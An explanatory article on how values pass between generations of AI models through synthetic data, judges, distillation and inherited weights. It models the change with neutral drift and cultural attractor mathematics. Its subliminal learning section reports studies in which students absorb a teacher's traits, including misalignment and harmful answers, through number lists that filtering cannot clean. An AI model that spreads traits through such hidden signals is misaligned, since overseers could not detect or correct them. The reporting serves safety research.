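# Cultural attractors and neutral drift as models of how AI values change across generations

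## How do values pass from one generation of AI models to the next?

Cultural attraction and neutral drift are two accounts of how ideas, customs and tastes change as people hand them on. Cultural attraction is the tendency of stories, words and habits to change toward certain forms because human minds and circumstances push them the same way each time. Neutral drift, an idea from genetics, is change by luck alone, in which some variants happen to leave more copies than others though none has an advantage. Both accounts can also be applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models increasingly learn from text, answers and judgments that earlier models produced. A leaning in an old model can therefore turn up in a new one, sometimes in altered form.

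A *generation* is one or more models that learned partly from material that earlier models produced. A *lineage* is a chain of generations in which each learns from the one before. A lineage can span several companies, since a Chinese laboratory's model may well write the answers used to train an American one.

### Training a language model

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. NVIDIA (2026) reports on its model page for Nemotron 3 Ultra that it used about 20 trillion tokens of text for this stage. The resulting model can continue any document but has no settled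 way of answering a question.

In fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-token procedure used in pretraining, so that it comes to reply in that style. In preference training, the model writes several answers to a request, a *judge* ranks or scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple rule, such as a program that checks a sum. Some developers also use distillation, which trains a *student* model to imitate text written by a *teacher* model or to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

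### Routes from an older model to a newer one

An older model can influence a newer one at any of these stages. This can happen without anyone deciding it should, when people post what chatbots write, crawlers collect the pages, and the next model is pretrained on them. Developers also generate such text on purpose. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models of the American company Arcee, mostly by having models rephrase web pages. NVIDIA's list of pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes 327 million tokens that Mixtral, a French model, generated from two collections of everyday moral situations, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry, so the data included Mixtral's way of describing right and wrong.

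Synthetic fine-tuning data passes on values in a more concentrated form, whether or not anyone wants them. To make chat examples for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of conversations, had the Chinese model GLM-5 write several candidate answers to each, and used a reward model (a model that scores answers) to pick the best. GLM-5 also wrote the user's messages in later turns. In internal audits, NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally produced answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed these answers with keyword and pattern filters, which catch only leanings that show up in recognizable wording.

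Most of the material that shapes a model's conduct is now synthetic. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reports that over 98% of alignment data (the data for fine-tuning and preference training) is synthetic in documented cases. The figure comes from 2024 reports on two models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Microsoft's Phi-4, so it is two years old and is weak evidence about developers who publish less. There is no sign of a return to human writing. NVIDIA describes the fine-tuning data of its June 2026 model as synthetic data for code, mathematics, science, instruction following and other areas.

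An AI judge passes on its preferences by deciding which answers count as good, even if it writes none of the training text. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a specialised "alignment teacher" with a new variant of the previous model's reward model. This variant compared every answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. Gemma also translated documents into Indian languages for the project and then graded the translations, which NVIDIA concedes may favour Gemma's own work.

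Weights can also pass down directly. Nemotron 3.5 Super began as a copy of Nemotron 3 Super, and NVIDIA then distilled the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra into it over a trillion tokens. Inheriting weights is common but not universal. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

Finally, developers carry over written specifications of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A specification shapes a model largely through the data people make from it, and developers can reuse that data for later models. NVIDIA assembled about 45,000 safety examples for Nemotron 3 Super, with answers that a model wrote under a response policy matched to each prompt. It kept them for Nemotron 3 Ultra, where translations into six languages brought the total to about 135,000,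 and then used largely the same blend for Nemotron 3.5. In this route, unlike the others, the later models trained on the original answers rather than successive copies, so errors could not accumulate between generations.

### Measuring a value

A *value* here is a model's measurable disposition to favour some options or stances, and its size is a share or score of the model's answers. This definition makes no claim about what the model wants or believes. For example, if a researcher asks a model a hundred times to choose between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100, and it chooses the coin toss 30 times, its value for risk on this question is 30%.

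In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured a model's political and social values by asking it 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and having GPT-4o label every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They took the average over a topic's questions as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

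Bhatia and colleagues' results also give early evidence of how values pass from one model to another. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training run. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, another machine-written set, gained 1 point in neutrality and 15 in support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5's habit of giving non-committal replies. That is plausible, though the two sets differ in their questions as well as in which model wrote the answers. Preference training afterwards changed the model's values less, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset mostly expressed the same values and left the algorithm little to learn from. Even so, one algorithm raised support on climate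 change by 27 points, and preference training could reshape values when the researchers built answer pairs that differed in stance. Values seem to be set mainly by the answers used in fine-tuning, most of which are now written by models.

### Subliminal learning

Anyone reading WildChat can see the neutral stance in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's data even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

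*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher model receives a standing instruction that it loves, say, cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the student model, which never sees the instruction, on the remaining lists and then ask it to name its favourite animal.

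Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Computer code also carried traits from teacher to student. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one disposed to give harmful answers, gave harmful answers themselves, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations. They caution that a preference for owls is a simple trait and that more complex traits need separate study.

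Transmission occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a training step on the teacher's output moves the student in roughly the direction the teacher has already moved, which affects its answers about animals as well as its numbers. If the starting weights differ, the same lists move the student in a different direction. A later test in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) is consistent with this. Researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen, for three animals. The largest rise in any of the six cases was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and most students ended below where they had started.

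The newest evidence suggests that this condition is a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small public models that exist in many variants, to change one shared property at a time. It counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. In the Pythia family, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When they shared starting weights but saw the pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When they shared neither, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, small but above chance. In OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing nothing, so the advantage seems to come from the whole pretrained model, including its starting weights,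 the pretraining data and its order.

Tang and colleagues also rebuilt the number lists by drawing each number at random, in proportion to how often the teacher had used it, ignoring its neighbours and the prompt. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Part of the signal is therefore how often each number appears, which no filter based on meaning would remove.

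Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues got it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it vanished when they fine-tuned the full model. It also depended on using the same instruction in training and testing. A student fine-tuned with Qwen's default instruction named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in only about 13% without it. Tang and colleagues got the effect with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so it is probably not just an artifact of LoRA, but it is still sensitive to context.

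Judges can pass on hidden traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal scored. The students saw no text from the judge. Their preference moved measurably toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental settings, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. The shifts were slight, typically several percent in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and in several settings the student still named the same animals as before when asked directly. However, when judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of that disposition did reach the students' answers.

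A Nemotron model trained on GLM-5's answers probably picks up little beyond what a reader could find in them. More may pass between models in the same family. In the last distillation stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, the student learns from the token-by-token probabilities of specialised teachers that branched off from the same checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) as the student. Those conditions are close to the ones under which Tang and colleagues found the most consistent transfer.

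### What can happen to a value on the way

Values vary both within a model and between models. A single model gives a range of answers when asked the same question a hundred times, and the average answer can differ from one model to another. Variation within models can exist without variation between them. If every model chose a coin toss over another option exactly half the time, each model's answers would vary, but all the models would have the same average.

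This section distinguishes three kinds of change. *Homogenization* means that values become less varied, either within one lineage or between lineages. *Amplification* means that a value becomes more frequent or stronger than it was in the starting material. *Loss* means that a value's frequency falls to zero, or too low for the next generation to learn it. In a hypothetical example, each model in two lineages, A and B, answers the gamble question a hundred times and can now also decline to choose. The table shows the starting answers and four possible outcomes some generations later.

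| | A: sure sum / coin toss / decline | B: sure sum / coin toss / decline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 / 20 / 10 | 50 / 40 / 10 |
| Homogenization between lineages | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Amplification of risk-taking | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 50 / 10 |
| Loss of declining | 75 / 25 / 0 | 55 / 45 / 0 |
| Homogenization within each lineage | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

When the lineages converge on 60/30/10, the difference between A and B disappears, but the average share of coin tosses stays at 30% and every option survives. Someone who watched only A would see risk-taking rise by half, so it matters to state the level of analysis. Under amplification, both lineages gain ten coin tosses and the gap between them stays the same. Loss removes an option from both lineages, and its ten answers are spread over the remaining options. In the last row, each model always picks the same option,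 but the two models pick different ones.

### Two pictures of the change

Under neutral drift, values change by chance. A new model learns from a limited sample of an older model's answers, and the sample never matches the source exactly. An answer that the old model gives once in a thousand tries will probably be missing from a sample of 500, and a new model trained only on that sample has no example of it. Gilestro compares the process to the way rare surnames die out by chance in small villages. These accidents add up over generations, so two lineages that start with the same values can end up with different ones. The Wright-Fisher model, which geneticists devised for neutral gene variants, is the standard mathematical model of neutral drift.

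In the attractor model, each learner changes what it receives, and because learners resemble one another, they tend to change it in the same direction. Many starting points therefore lead to the same region, called a cultural attractor. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews experiments in which large groups of people invented categories from scratch. Separate groups arrived at very similar systems although their members differed a good deal, and weak shared biases were enough to produce this. For language models, the shared bias could come from what a network learns most readily, from the training objective, or from the preferences of a judge. Chance still affects the outcome, but repeating the process should give a similar result.

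In much writing on AI, including work by Bhatia and colleagues, "value drift" means any change in a model's values. From here on, *drift* means only change through chance sampling.

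## How do values change if nothing favours any of them?

Even if a new model copies its teacher's answers exactly, and no judge or filter favours one answer over another, sampling alone will change its values a little. We can use the Wright-Fisher model to calculate how large these changes are and where they lead over many generations. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright devised it independently around 1930, as Blythe and McKane (2007) recount in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*.

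### The Wright-Fisher model step by step

Suppose the old model expresses a value in a share p of its answers. It writes n independent answers, and the number that express the value follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The new model learns to express the value exactly as often as it occurs in that sample, then writes n answers for its own successor, and so on. In *Population genetics*, Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024) derive the main properties of this model of drift from the binomial distribution.

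On average the sample contains np answers that express the value, so the expected share in the next generation is still p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For a value at 20% and a sample of 100 answers, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so the new share will usually lie between 16% and 24%. If it is 23%, the expected share in the following generation is also 23%, with no tendency to return to 20%.

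Sampling also reduces *variety*, which here means the chance that two answers picked at random from a model differ. Two answers picked from the new model have a 1/n chance of tracing back to the same one of the n answers in the training sample, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate answers from the old model, and they differ as often as any two of its answers do. Each generation therefore keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/n of the previous generation's variety, and after t generations (1 − 1/n)^t of the original variety is left. Half is gone after about 0.69n generations.

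The process stops only at fixation, when one variant has replaced all the others. Blythe and McKane derive the probability of fixation from the fact that a variant's expected share stays constant. If a variant starts with share p, its expected share is still p at the end, when its actual share is either 0 or 1, so it must reach 1 with probability p. If a hundred lineages start with a value in 2% of their answers, about two will eventually express it in every answer, a fiftyfold rise due only to chance, and the rest will lose it. Each lineage becomes uniform, while the differences between lineages grow.

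If a value appears in a share p of answers, the next sample of n answers will not contain it with probability (1 − p)^n. The table applies these formulas to a value that starts in 2% of answers.

| Independent samples per generation | Chance that the next sample misses the value | Standard deviation of its share after one generation | Variety left after 10 generations | Generations to halve variety |
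|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 4.4 points | 35% | 7 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.4 points | 90% | 69 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.14 points | 99.9% | 6,900 |
| 50,000 | almost 0 | 0.06 points | 99.98% | 35,000 |

At one generation every three months, 35,000 generations would take almost 9,000 years. Drift is also slow in large biological populations. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues calculate that it would take 28 million years to halve the genetic variety of a million people. Over the handful of generations that matter for AI, drift can therefore change values much only where the number of independent samples is small.

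Even a large sample can lose a rare value, because the value's survival depends on np, the expected number of copies in the sample. A value in 2% of 100 answers and a value in 0.02% of 10,000 answers both have two expected copies, so each has about a 13% chance of being missing from the sample.

### Neutral theory in genetics and culture

Fisher thought drift played at most a minor part in evolution, and for decades most biologists agreed. In 1968 Motoo Kimura argued that most changes in DNA and proteins are neutral. Under his theory, if each of n gene copies mutates with probability u per generation, n × u new variants appear, and each has a 1/n chance of eventually taking over. Multiplying the two gives u, so new variants should replace old ones at the mutation rate, however large the population. Kimura found support for this in how fast proteins had changed in different vertebrates. He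 still attributed the evolution of bodies and behaviour to natural selection.

The archaeologist Lewis Binford proposed "cultural drift" in the 1960s. In 1981, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a book that adapted the mathematics of population genetics to cultural transmission. But according to the review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (2017), archaeologists did not use neutral models until the 1990s, when Fraser Neiman compared the diversity of decoration on ancient pottery from Illinois with the diversity that random copying would produce.

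The best-known application is *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004). In its model, each person copies the variant of someone picked at random from the previous time step, except for a small fraction who invent a new one. Simulations produce a few very popular variants and many rare ones, whose frequencies roughly follow a power law (a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic). Bentley and colleagues found the same pattern in the first names of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, in decorative motifs on Neolithic pottery from a valley near Bonn, and in patent citations. They concluded that people often choose such things without regard to their merits, and proposed the neutral model as a null hypothesis, to be kept until the data contradict it.

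Later work has contradicted it in two of these three domains. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that almost entirely deterministic forces govern the rise and fall of baby names, even though the distribution of their popularity resembles that of pure drift. They liken the spread of a name to an infection with delay and memory. Shennan, who had worked on the original paper, found with Kandler (2013) that neutral copying does not adequately describe how pottery decoration changed in early Neolithic Central Europe. The distribution of variants at one moment is evidently weak evidence of drift, since processes with a definite direction can produce the same distribution. A survey of the values of today's AI models would be weak evidence for the same reason, and telling the processes apart takes a record of change over time.

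### An exact result for recycled text

Names and pots are only an analogy for language models. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that in a simple case, text that models write and relearn follows the Wright-Fisher model exactly. Riis studies n-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the preceding words in the training text. (The n in this name is a length in words, not a sample size.) The simplest version ignores the preceding words and reproduces only the overall frequency of each word. In every generation the model writes a batch of M words, which replaces a fraction α of the public text. If a form, meaning a word or a set of words, has share p(t) in generation t, then

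p(t+1) = (1 − α) p(t) + α K/M,

where K is the number of times the form turns up in the batch, a binomial count with M draws and probability p(t). Part (a) of Riis's Theorem 1 states that the expected share does not change, that its variance in one generation is α²p(1 − p)/M, and that the batch misses the form with probability (1 − p)^M.

When α = 1, the new batch replaces all the text, so a form that is absent from one batch is lost permanently. When α is smaller, the form survives in the text that remains. Suppose each batch has 100 words and replaces a quarter of the text. A form with a 2% share has a 13% chance of being absent from the batch, but its share then falls to 1.5% rather than zero. The variance is a sixteenth of what it would be if batches of the same size replaced all the text, so the form's share changes much more slowly.

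This equation assumes that the form keeps exactly its old share of the retained text. In an appendix, Riis treats the retained text as a random selection from a corpus of fixed size, so a rare form can disappear from that text too. The form then either takes over the whole corpus, with a probability equal to its starting share, or disappears. Retaining old text delays the result but does not change the probability of either outcome, whatever the value of α.

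Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47% of Doyle's distinct words remained, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. Only about a fifth of three-word sequences survived for Doyle and a sixth for the other two. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text in each generation, more than 80% of the words remained for all three.

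Drift can cause losses this large even in Doyle's corpus of about four million words. A word that occurs once has about a 37% chance of missing the next batch whether the corpus has a thousand words or a billion, and most of the words in any vocabulary are rare. Losing them barely reduces variety in the earlier sense, because rare words contribute almost nothing to the chance that two random words differ. For four million independent words, the formula (1 − 1/n)^t gives a loss of variety of about 0.0003% over 12 generations. A developer who tracked only the overall spread of a model's answers could therefore miss the disappearance of its rarest stances.

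### The effective number of samples

The formulas hold for independent samples, and 50,000 answers may contain far fewer than 50,000 independent samples. Geneticists handle this problem with the *effective population size*, the size of an ideal Wright-Fisher population in which drift would run as fast as it does in the real one. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) extended the concept to culture. For a population of constant size N, the effective size equals (N − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in how many times the next generation copies each individual, so more unequal copying makes the effective size smaller.

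Suppose a developer has 50,000 answers from an old model, picks 500 of them at random, and makes a hundred close paraphrases of each. The new dataset also has 50,000 answers, but they all descend from 500 of the originals. The number of copies per original answer therefore has a variance of 99, which gives an effective size of about 505. If the paraphrases preserve a value, that value will drift about as much as if the developer had trained on only the 500 answers.

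A single small generation also has a lasting effect. In an example from Deffner and colleagues, a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 people ten generations ago and then recovered has an effective size of only about 92. Effective size over several generations is the harmonic mean of the generations' sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest one. By the same arithmetic, a lineage that trains on 50,000 independent answers in nine generations and on 100 in the tenth has an effective size of about 980.

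Deffner and colleagues add that every cultural trait has its own effective size, because people learn different traits in different ways. A lineage of models will likewise have no single effective size. It may pass on the habit of answering politely through millions of examples and its view of an obscure moral question through a few dozen.

### Where the effective number may be small

The number of relevant examples is therefore the obvious thing to check. If only 50 of NVIDIA's 45,000 safety examples touched on a particular moral question, and the developer generated fresh answers for each new model, a stance found in 2% of answers would be absent from those 50 about 36% of the time. NVIDIA reused most of the old answers, though, and reused answers cannot drift because they are not sampled again. Rephrased web pages have a similar weakness to the paraphrases above, because ten versions of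 one page usually express the same opinion.

Developers also discard much of what their models write, as NVIDIA did when it kept only the best-scored answers for its chat data. If the scores are unrelated to some value, the choice leaves its expected share alone, but only the retained answers count towards n. Keeping one answer in eight from 50,000 leaves 6,250, still enough to make drift negligible for all but rare values. The reduction matters more for a small, hand-picked dataset. (If the scores do depend on the value, the result is selection and not drift.)

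The training run also introduces chance. Two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, because the algorithm sees the examples in a different order or starts from different random numbers. The resulting shift affects every answer the model writes, so collecting more answers does not average it out. Suppose a value's share averages 20% across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Setting p(1 − p)/n equal to the variance gives an effective n of 400, even with 50,000 training answers. The 2 points are hypothetical, and measuring the real figure requires several full training runs, which few developers can afford for their largest models. If the real figure were that large, chance differences between runs would matter far more than the sampling of answers.

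Developers are the smallest group. Gilestro notes that the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models in 2026, but that most of them are fine-tuned, distilled or merged versions of a few foundation models. Deffner and colleagues call this one-to-many transmission, and it can make the effective population size much smaller than the actual count. Suppose five developers each pick one of the five current models at random as the only teacher for their next model. Each current model has a 33% chance of not being picked, and the variety among the five halves in about three generations. Real developers combine several teachers with human text, which slows this loss, but it speeds up if most of them choose the same popular teacher. Either way, chance events, such as which company happened to release a cheap and capable model in a given spring, could plausibly change which values are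 common within a few years.

### Where the analogy strains

Blythe and McKane point out that neutrality in language change requires speakers to treat two variants as equally useful and to attach no prestige to either. For a model's value to be neutral, the training algorithm, the judge, the filters and the people who choose the data must not favour it or its alternatives. That may be true of a preference for one fictional character's name over another, but it is much less likely for a stance on immigration or a readiness to refuse requests, which developers measure and adjust.

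Loss is also less final in a neural network than in a gene pool. An n-gram model without smoothing gives zero probability to anything absent from its training data, so a lost form cannot return. A new language model, however, has usually been pretrained on a large corpus before fine-tuning. A stance missing from the fine-tuning answers may still have appeared in a novel or newspaper in that corpus, and the model may express it in response to a relevant question. Fine-tuning can make such a stance too rare to observe without removing it.

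The most serious difficulty is that trained networks do not copy faithfully. Gilestro ran several kinds through the same loop of generating data and retraining on it. Two small networks that produced sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, and so lost variety more slowly than the Wright-Fisher model predicts. An image network lost variety faster because it favoured what was already common, and went from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one adjustable bias to the copying step, so the Wright-Fisher model remains useful as a baseline, although a learner with such a bias is no longer neutral.

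Even a modest bias can have a much larger effect than drift. Suppose a model gives one of two one-word answers 20% of the time, and its developer samples from it at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely. That answer's share falls to about 6% in a single generation. With 50,000 independent samples, chance alone would typically change the share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

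Experiments with pictures show what such a push looks like over several generations. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept the Wright-Fisher model as an account of how language models lose words when they train on their own text. But they found a different kind of change when they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for several rounds. The pictures grew more blurred when the model was set to follow its prompts loosely, while close following led to saturated colours and repeating patterns. Each setting led to the same kind of damage on all four sets of images they tried. Under drift, a trait's expected average should stay the same while its variety disappears. In Yoon and colleagues' own model, each round discards pictures from one or both ends of the range, and the average moves steadily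 in one direction while the spread settles at a stable level. A larger sample would not stop that movement, because it does not come from sampling error.

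## What is a cultural attractor, and how does it differ from selection?

Chance alone cannot explain why Yoon and colleagues' image generator kept deteriorating in the same ways. Folktales and customs also tend to change in similar ways wherever people pass them on. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber built a theory of culture around this tendency in the 1990s.

### Stability without accurate copying

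People remember and repeat things inaccurately, yet Cinderella has survived centuries of retelling. If tellers changed the story at random, its versions would diverge until nobody could recognise them as one story. In a short essay that Bownds (2011) reposted on a blog, Sperber argues that the changes instead tend to bring a story back toward certain forms, which he calls cultural attractors. For instance, if someone tells Little Red Riding Hood without the happy ending, later tellers are likely to put it back.

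*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) traces this to how people learn. A learner preserves part of what she receives and reconstructs the rest from what she already knows. A student who sees a misspelled word on the blackboard will often spell it correctly in her notes, so she doesn't copy the lecturer's mistake. Similarly, the first things a child hears called "red" may be rather brown or orange, but her colour vision makes one shade stand out, and she takes that shade as the centre of the word's meaning. Other children have the same kind of colour vision, so they settle on nearly the same shade. Colour vision doesn't make a shade stand out in this way for "crimson" or "indigo", and their meanings vary more between speakers and between languages.

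An experiment with invented colour words fits this account. As Acerbi and Mesoudi recount in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015), Xu and colleagues taught a first participant random pairings of made-up words and shades. Each later participant learned the pairings the previous one produced. Over 13 such steps, the words came to divide up the colours much as real colour terms do.

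Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, used a simulation to test whether a shared tendency of this kind is enough to keep a tradition stable. They scattered 100 items over a square, where an item's position represented two of its features, such as the length and width of an arrowhead. At each step they replaced every item with a new one derived from an old item picked at random. When new items differed from old ones in a random direction, the centre of the population wandered over the long run, even if the differences were very small. When new items tended to land nearer the middle of the square, the population gathered there and stayed, although the simulation neither copied items accurately nor favoured some over others. The researchers built in the pull toward the middle, so the simulation shows that such a pull can keep a tradition stable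 but not how often real learners share one.

### Two ways to pronounce "data"

Claidière and colleagues illustrate attraction with the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. Suppose that at first almost everyone says "dar-ta", as in Latin, but that "day-ta" fits the sounds of English better. People who learn the word from "dar-ta" speakers will often say "day-ta", while the reverse will be rare. The researchers represent this with an "evolutionary causal matrix", which uses invented numbers to show how many new utterances of each kind one existing utterance brings about in the next time step.

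| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" brings about | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" brings about | 0.1 | 5 |

If there are A utterances of "dar-ta" and B of "day-ta", the numbers in the next step are

A′ = 5A + 0.1B

B′ = 4A + 5B.

Dividing each number by the total gives the shares. If "day-ta" starts at 0.1%, it rises to 44% after one step, 61% after two and 70% after three. Claidière and colleagues report that it has settled at 86% after 40 steps. To see why it stops there, write r for the ratio A/B. The two equations give

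r′ = (5r + 0.1)/(4r + 5),

and r stays the same from one step to the next when 4r² = 0.1, which makes it about 0.158. That corresponds to 14% "dar-ta" and 86% "day-ta".

This result doesn't depend on the starting point. If everyone said "day-ta" to begin with, "dar-ta" would appear in 2% of utterances after one step and then climb to the same 14%. Under drift, a pronunciation that nobody used would stay absent.

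An utterance of either pronunciation produces five more of its own kind, but "dar-ta" produces nine new utterances in total and "day-ta" only 5.1. If we scale the rows so both have the same total, "dar-ta" settles at about 4% instead of 14%. The matrix therefore combines two processes. Learners convert "dar-ta" into "day-ta", and "dar-ta" speakers, for whatever reason, have more learners.

The same kind of matrix can describe other processes with different numbers. If one variant makes 4 copies of itself, another makes 5, and they almost never turn into each other, the second takes over, which is ordinary selection. If each variant slightly reduces the other, the more common one drives the other out. If each slightly helps the other, as when a political party's success brings out its opponents' voters, they end up equally common. Claidière and colleagues conclude that selection is a special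 case of attraction.

### Attractors and their causes

Calling "day-ta" an attractor does not explain why people say it. Sperber, quoted in Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?* (2017), writes that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". Claidière and colleagues likewise treat an attractor as a description of a statistical tendency. The causes of that tendency, which they call *factors of attraction*, explain it. In the "data" example, the factor is the sound system of English.

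Such factors can lie outside the learner's mind. The encyclopedia OECS gives the example of dry stone walling. Builders around the world learn it partly from each other, but gravity and the shapes of the available stones also lead them to the same solutions. Sunlight and nearby lakes or seas may affect whether a language has a separate word for blue. Buskell adds an example from the anthropologist Olivier Morin. Men in Qing China wore the Manchu haircut, a braid behind a shaved head, because the dynasty had made it compulsory on pain of death.

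The same caution applies to language models. If several model lineages come to give neutral answers about immigration, calling this "an attractor at neutrality" only names the pattern. To explain it, we have to identify a cause, such as the pretraining text or a standing instruction, and changing that cause should move the attractor.

Buskell found that researchers use the word "attractor" for four things: a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that is becoming more common, and an equilibrium where frequencies settle. Even in the "data" example, these uses can identify different attractors. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase, but "day-ta" increases only if it starts below 86%. If it starts at 100%, it declines, and "dar-ta" would be the attractor by that definition.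 Calling the 86% mixture the attractor is clearer, since the changes lead there from any starting point.

A value's attractor can therefore be a share of a model's answers, such as expressing the value in 86% of them. Different lineages drawn toward that share would become more alike, but each model's answers would still vary.

### Boyd and Richerson's forces

Another tradition in the study of culture starts from population genetics. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) modelled the forces that make a cultural variant more or less common. Four of these forces have close analogues in AI training. In the equations below, p is the variant's share in one generation and p′ is its share in the next. The equations all assume a population so large that drift is negligible.

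*Guided variation* is the closest to Sperber's idea. Learners acquire a variant, alter it in a consistent direction, for instance by trial and error, and pass on the altered version. A simple form is

p′ = p + β(1 − p),

where β is the fraction of learners without the favoured variant who arrive at it on their own. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use the same expression for the pull of an attractor on a belief that varies continuously between 0 and 1.

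*Direct bias*, or content bias, is a preference for a variant because of what it is, such as a sharper tool or a funnier joke. In the version that Mesoudi gives in *Model 3*, part of an online tutorial, everyone who lacks the variant meets one random member of the previous generation. If that person has the variant, the learner adopts it with probability s. A share 1 − p of people lack the variant, and each has a chance p of meeting someone who has it, so

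p′ = p + s p(1 − p).

*Conformist bias* means adopting the commonest variant more often than its frequency alone would imply. Mesoudi, in *Model 5*, follows Boyd and Richerson in letting each learner observe three people. An unbiased learner who sees the variant in two of the three adopts it with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D runs from 0 for no conformity to 1 for always following the majority. Adding up all the possible groups of three gives

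p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 is negative when p is below 50% and positive when it is above. Conformity therefore shrinks minorities and enlarges majorities, whatever the variant is. At exactly 50% it has no effect, but it amplifies any chance departure from that point.

*Model-based bias* means copying particular people because of who they are. (Here "model" has its older sense of someone to imitate.) If people with the variant have 1 + s learners for every one that other people have, then

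p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp).

When a variant causes its bearers' success, copying successful people has much the same result as direct bias. But as Mesoudi points out in *Model 4*, people also copy things that have nothing to do with success, such as a footballer's hairstyle. In his simulation, a useful trait started out rare, and nearly everyone who had it also had the same useless trait. As learners copied the successful, the useless trait spread to nearly the whole population, a process Mesoudi calls hitch-hiking.

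The table applies the four equations with β, s and D all set to 0.1.

| Force | From 0%, after one generation | From 2%, after one | From 50%, after one | From 2%, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided variation | 10% | 11.8% | 55% | 66% |
| Direct bias | 0% | 2.2% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Conformist bias | 0% | 1.8% | 50% | 0.7% |
| Model-based bias | 0% | 2.2% | 52.4% | 5.0% |

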